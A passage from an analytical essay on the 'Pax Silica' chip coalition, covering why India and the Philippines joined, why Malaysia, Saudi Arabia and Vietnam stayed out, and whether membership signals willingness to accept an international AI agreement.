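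India's value to the coalition evidently didn't rest on its Dholera fab. India signed about 28 months before the date now set for commercial production there, and it was among the ten that signed in San Francisco four months after the fab's delay became public in July. India has roughly a fifth of the world's chip designers and a market that nearly every AI company wants. It also has its own reasons to rely less on China, with which it has a disputed border. At the signing, Helberg described membership as a refusal of "weaponised dependency", according to ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*.

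The Philippines joined to attract investment. Its officials discussed Pax Silica with Helberg as a way to deepen economic cooperation with the United States, according to the Philippine Embassy's *Philippines Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). Bean thinks the planned zone on Luzon could be used to package chips, refine minerals and manufacture goods at lower labour costs.

The replaceability test therefore explains very little about who joined. Malaysia does better on it than any of these four, apart from India's designers, mainly because of Intel's complex in Penang, yet Malaysia has not joined. Several of the newest signatories have almost no chip industry, including Chile and Argentina, which have minerals, and Panama, which has the canal.

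### Why has Malaysia stayed out?

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim restated Malaysia's neutrality several times in 2026. In July he told a conference, "We take principled stances and positions but not sides," according to Xinhua's *Malaysia will maintain independent, neutral foreign policy* (2026). On 18 November, three days after the San Francisco signing, he said that every country has the right to choose its own direction, whatever its size or economic strength, according to Nizam's *Malaysia kekal ambil sikap berkecuali* (2026). The following week, The Star's commentary *Pax Silica* (2026) described the government as determined to avoid taking sides while admitting that this would not be easy.

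On 30 November, Anwar said he would accept Washington's conditions for American companies that invest in Malaysian chip plants, including a ban on exports to China, but would not apply them to investors from other countries. He said Chinese investors could sell to their home market because "that is their right" (Fadli, 2026, *Malaysia won't get involved in US-China chip war, says Anwar*).

Malaysia made a more specific commitment than any in the Pax Silica Declaration when it accepted that ban for American companies. It also requires its own permits for exports of American AI chips. A country can evidently help enforce American controls while refusing to join the coalition, and signing the declaration does not oblige a member to tighten any controls.

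Anwar's approach works better for ordinary chips than for AI chips. He classifies companies by their investors' nationality, but American export controls apply to the technology. A Chinese-owned plant in Penang that packaged advanced processors with American machines could still need an American licence to sell them to China. Malaysia has far more freedom to decide about the power and display chips that most such plants handle.

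Malaysia's main reason to stay out is that joining could offend China, its largest trading partner. The Pax Silica Declaration doesn't name China or forbid trade with it, so Malaysia could sign without cancelling any contracts. But the declaration's references to "overcapacity and unfair dumping practices" are almost certainly aimed at China. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. The newspaper has an obvious interest in criticizing the coalition, but a government that depends on Chinese investors has to take the reaction seriously.

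Malaysia's case for joining depends on what would happen in a shortage. Elcano distinguishes the coalition's allies from its clients, who can buy chips on Washington's terms but would be served after the allies if supplies were disrupted. This is plausible, and being served second could be expensive for Malaysia's data centres while chips are scarce. But the declaration doesn't guarantee members priority, and membership did not exempt Singapore from the new licence rule. Malaysia seems to have lost little by waiting so far. It also has yet to ratify its trade agreement with the United States, so joining now would give up a bargaining point.

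Neutrality also has drawbacks. The Star's *‘Malaysia must stay neutral on chips issue’* (2026) reports an argument from George Town, Penang's capital, that Malaysia should not have to give up its freedom to deal with other partners in order to meet American requirements on chips. Malaysia can do both only as long as Washington accepts rules that cover some companies in Malaysia and not others.

### Other reasons to stay out

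Saudi Arabia has the least need of Pax Silica. Varghese reports that Helberg, when asked about Riyadh, replied that the US and Saudi Arabia had already negotiated their own substantial AI deal. A month before the coalition was formed, Saudi Arabia's Humain won approval for as many Nvidia chips as the UAE's G42. Because Saudi Arabia can bargain directly with Washington, it gains little from signing a declaration that allocates no chips. Joining might also complicate its business with China.

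Vietnam faces much the same choice as Malaysia, since China is its largest supplier and the United States its largest customer. Elcano expects American, South Korean and Japanese companies to keep investing in assembly plants in Vietnam and Malaysia whether or not these countries join the coalition. If so, they can stay out without endangering the assembly industry they already have.

Membership can also be unpopular at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against the proposed hub in November. Demonstrators had also gathered outside the American embassy in Manila in August. The declaration doesn't require members to build anything, but if a government joined to attract investment, voters can judge it by where the data centres and factories go.

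### Will the coalition achieve much?

Bean, of the Washington think tank ORF America, considers Pax Silica the best-placed group for keeping the United States and its partners ahead in technology. He likes its loose structure because Washington can tailor a separate deal to each country's strengths. He also acknowledges the usual criticisms that the group is non-binding and unfocused, centres on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico. He found few tangible results by the summer apart from the AI Opportunity statement, though he thought a training scheme with Stanford University and a shipping project in Panama were promising.

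Bean wanted the coalition to produce concrete investments, contracts to buy minerals, the start of construction on projects or money in the American budget by its first anniversary in December 2026. The San Francisco Declaration is none of these. In mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the $250 million fund Congress had appropriated or the State Department had spent. It also found no recipient for the Panama contract, though it cautioned that one may still exist. A Senate committee has asked the State Department for a strategy, which may bring money later.

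The Elcano Royal Institute is more doubtful and sees Pax Silica as a political message that renames deals Washington already had. It expects members to depend on Chinese mineral processing for at least another decade, because China does almost 90% of the world's rare-earth refining. It also doubts that the United States will exclude outsiders, since Nvidia wants to sell to them. In December 2025, the month the coalition began, Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China.

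These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because Bean is mostly interested in building ports, mines and factories together, and Elcano in whether the group can control access to chips. A loose coalition can build things together reasonably well if it gets the funding. It would need common rules and a way to enforce them to control access to chips, and it has neither. An AI agreement would depend much more on that control than on joint building.

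### Would the same countries join an AI agreement?

Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 25 in eight months, mostly by adding countries that control no chokepoint. An AI agreement might not spread as fast, because joining Pax Silica requires almost nothing of a country and so tells other governments little about whether it would accept limits.

A small calculation shows why. Let *p* be the chance, before a country signs anything, that it would accept limits on AI. Let *a* be the chance that such a country signs a given text, and *b* the chance that a country unwilling to accept limits signs it too. After it signs, the chance that it would accept limits is

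*ap* / (*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose *p* is 30% and *a* is 90%. Pax Silica attracts nearly everyone who wants American technology, so *b* might be 80%. Signing then raises the chance only from 30% to 33%. If the text required inspections and a cap on computing power, *b* might be 10%, and signing would raise the chance to 79%. These numbers are invented, but the two cases would still differ with any reasonable choice of numbers.

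For some members, *b* could even be higher than *a*. The UAE joined while planning a five-gigawatt campus, and a cap on AI would threaten that investment. A government that wanted to restrain AI might well have hesitated to join a coalition whose leader speaks of winning a race. In that case, joining would be slight evidence that a member was unwilling to accept limits.

The best counterargument is that these governments joined because they want chips. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China to get access to them, so it might also accept inspections if its chip supply depended on it. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty relies on the same incentive. Membership of Pax Silica is some evidence that American pressure works on a country, but the bilateral deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia are better evidence because they contain real conditions. Neither shows that a government would accept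 a limit on its total number of chips.

A further difficulty is that Scher and colleagues want China to lead the agreement alongside the United States, while Pax Silica exists largely to reduce its members' dependence on China and keep sensitive technology from it. China would be very unlikely to accept inspectors who answered to such a group. India might also object if, after it joined the US-led coalition, the agreement gave China, its main rival, easier access to chips.

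The shipping project in Panama may be the most useful part of Pax Silica for an AI agreement. On 12 August the State Department invited bids of up to $50 million to build a system that would compare manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, verify shipments cryptographically and flag risky cargo. Applications closed eight days later. Bean notes that such tracking could help enforce export controls on AI chips, and that a second phase would include India and Indonesia, which has not signed the declaration. Indonesian customs officers could therefore check chip shipments with the same system as officers in Panama, even if Indonesia never joined.
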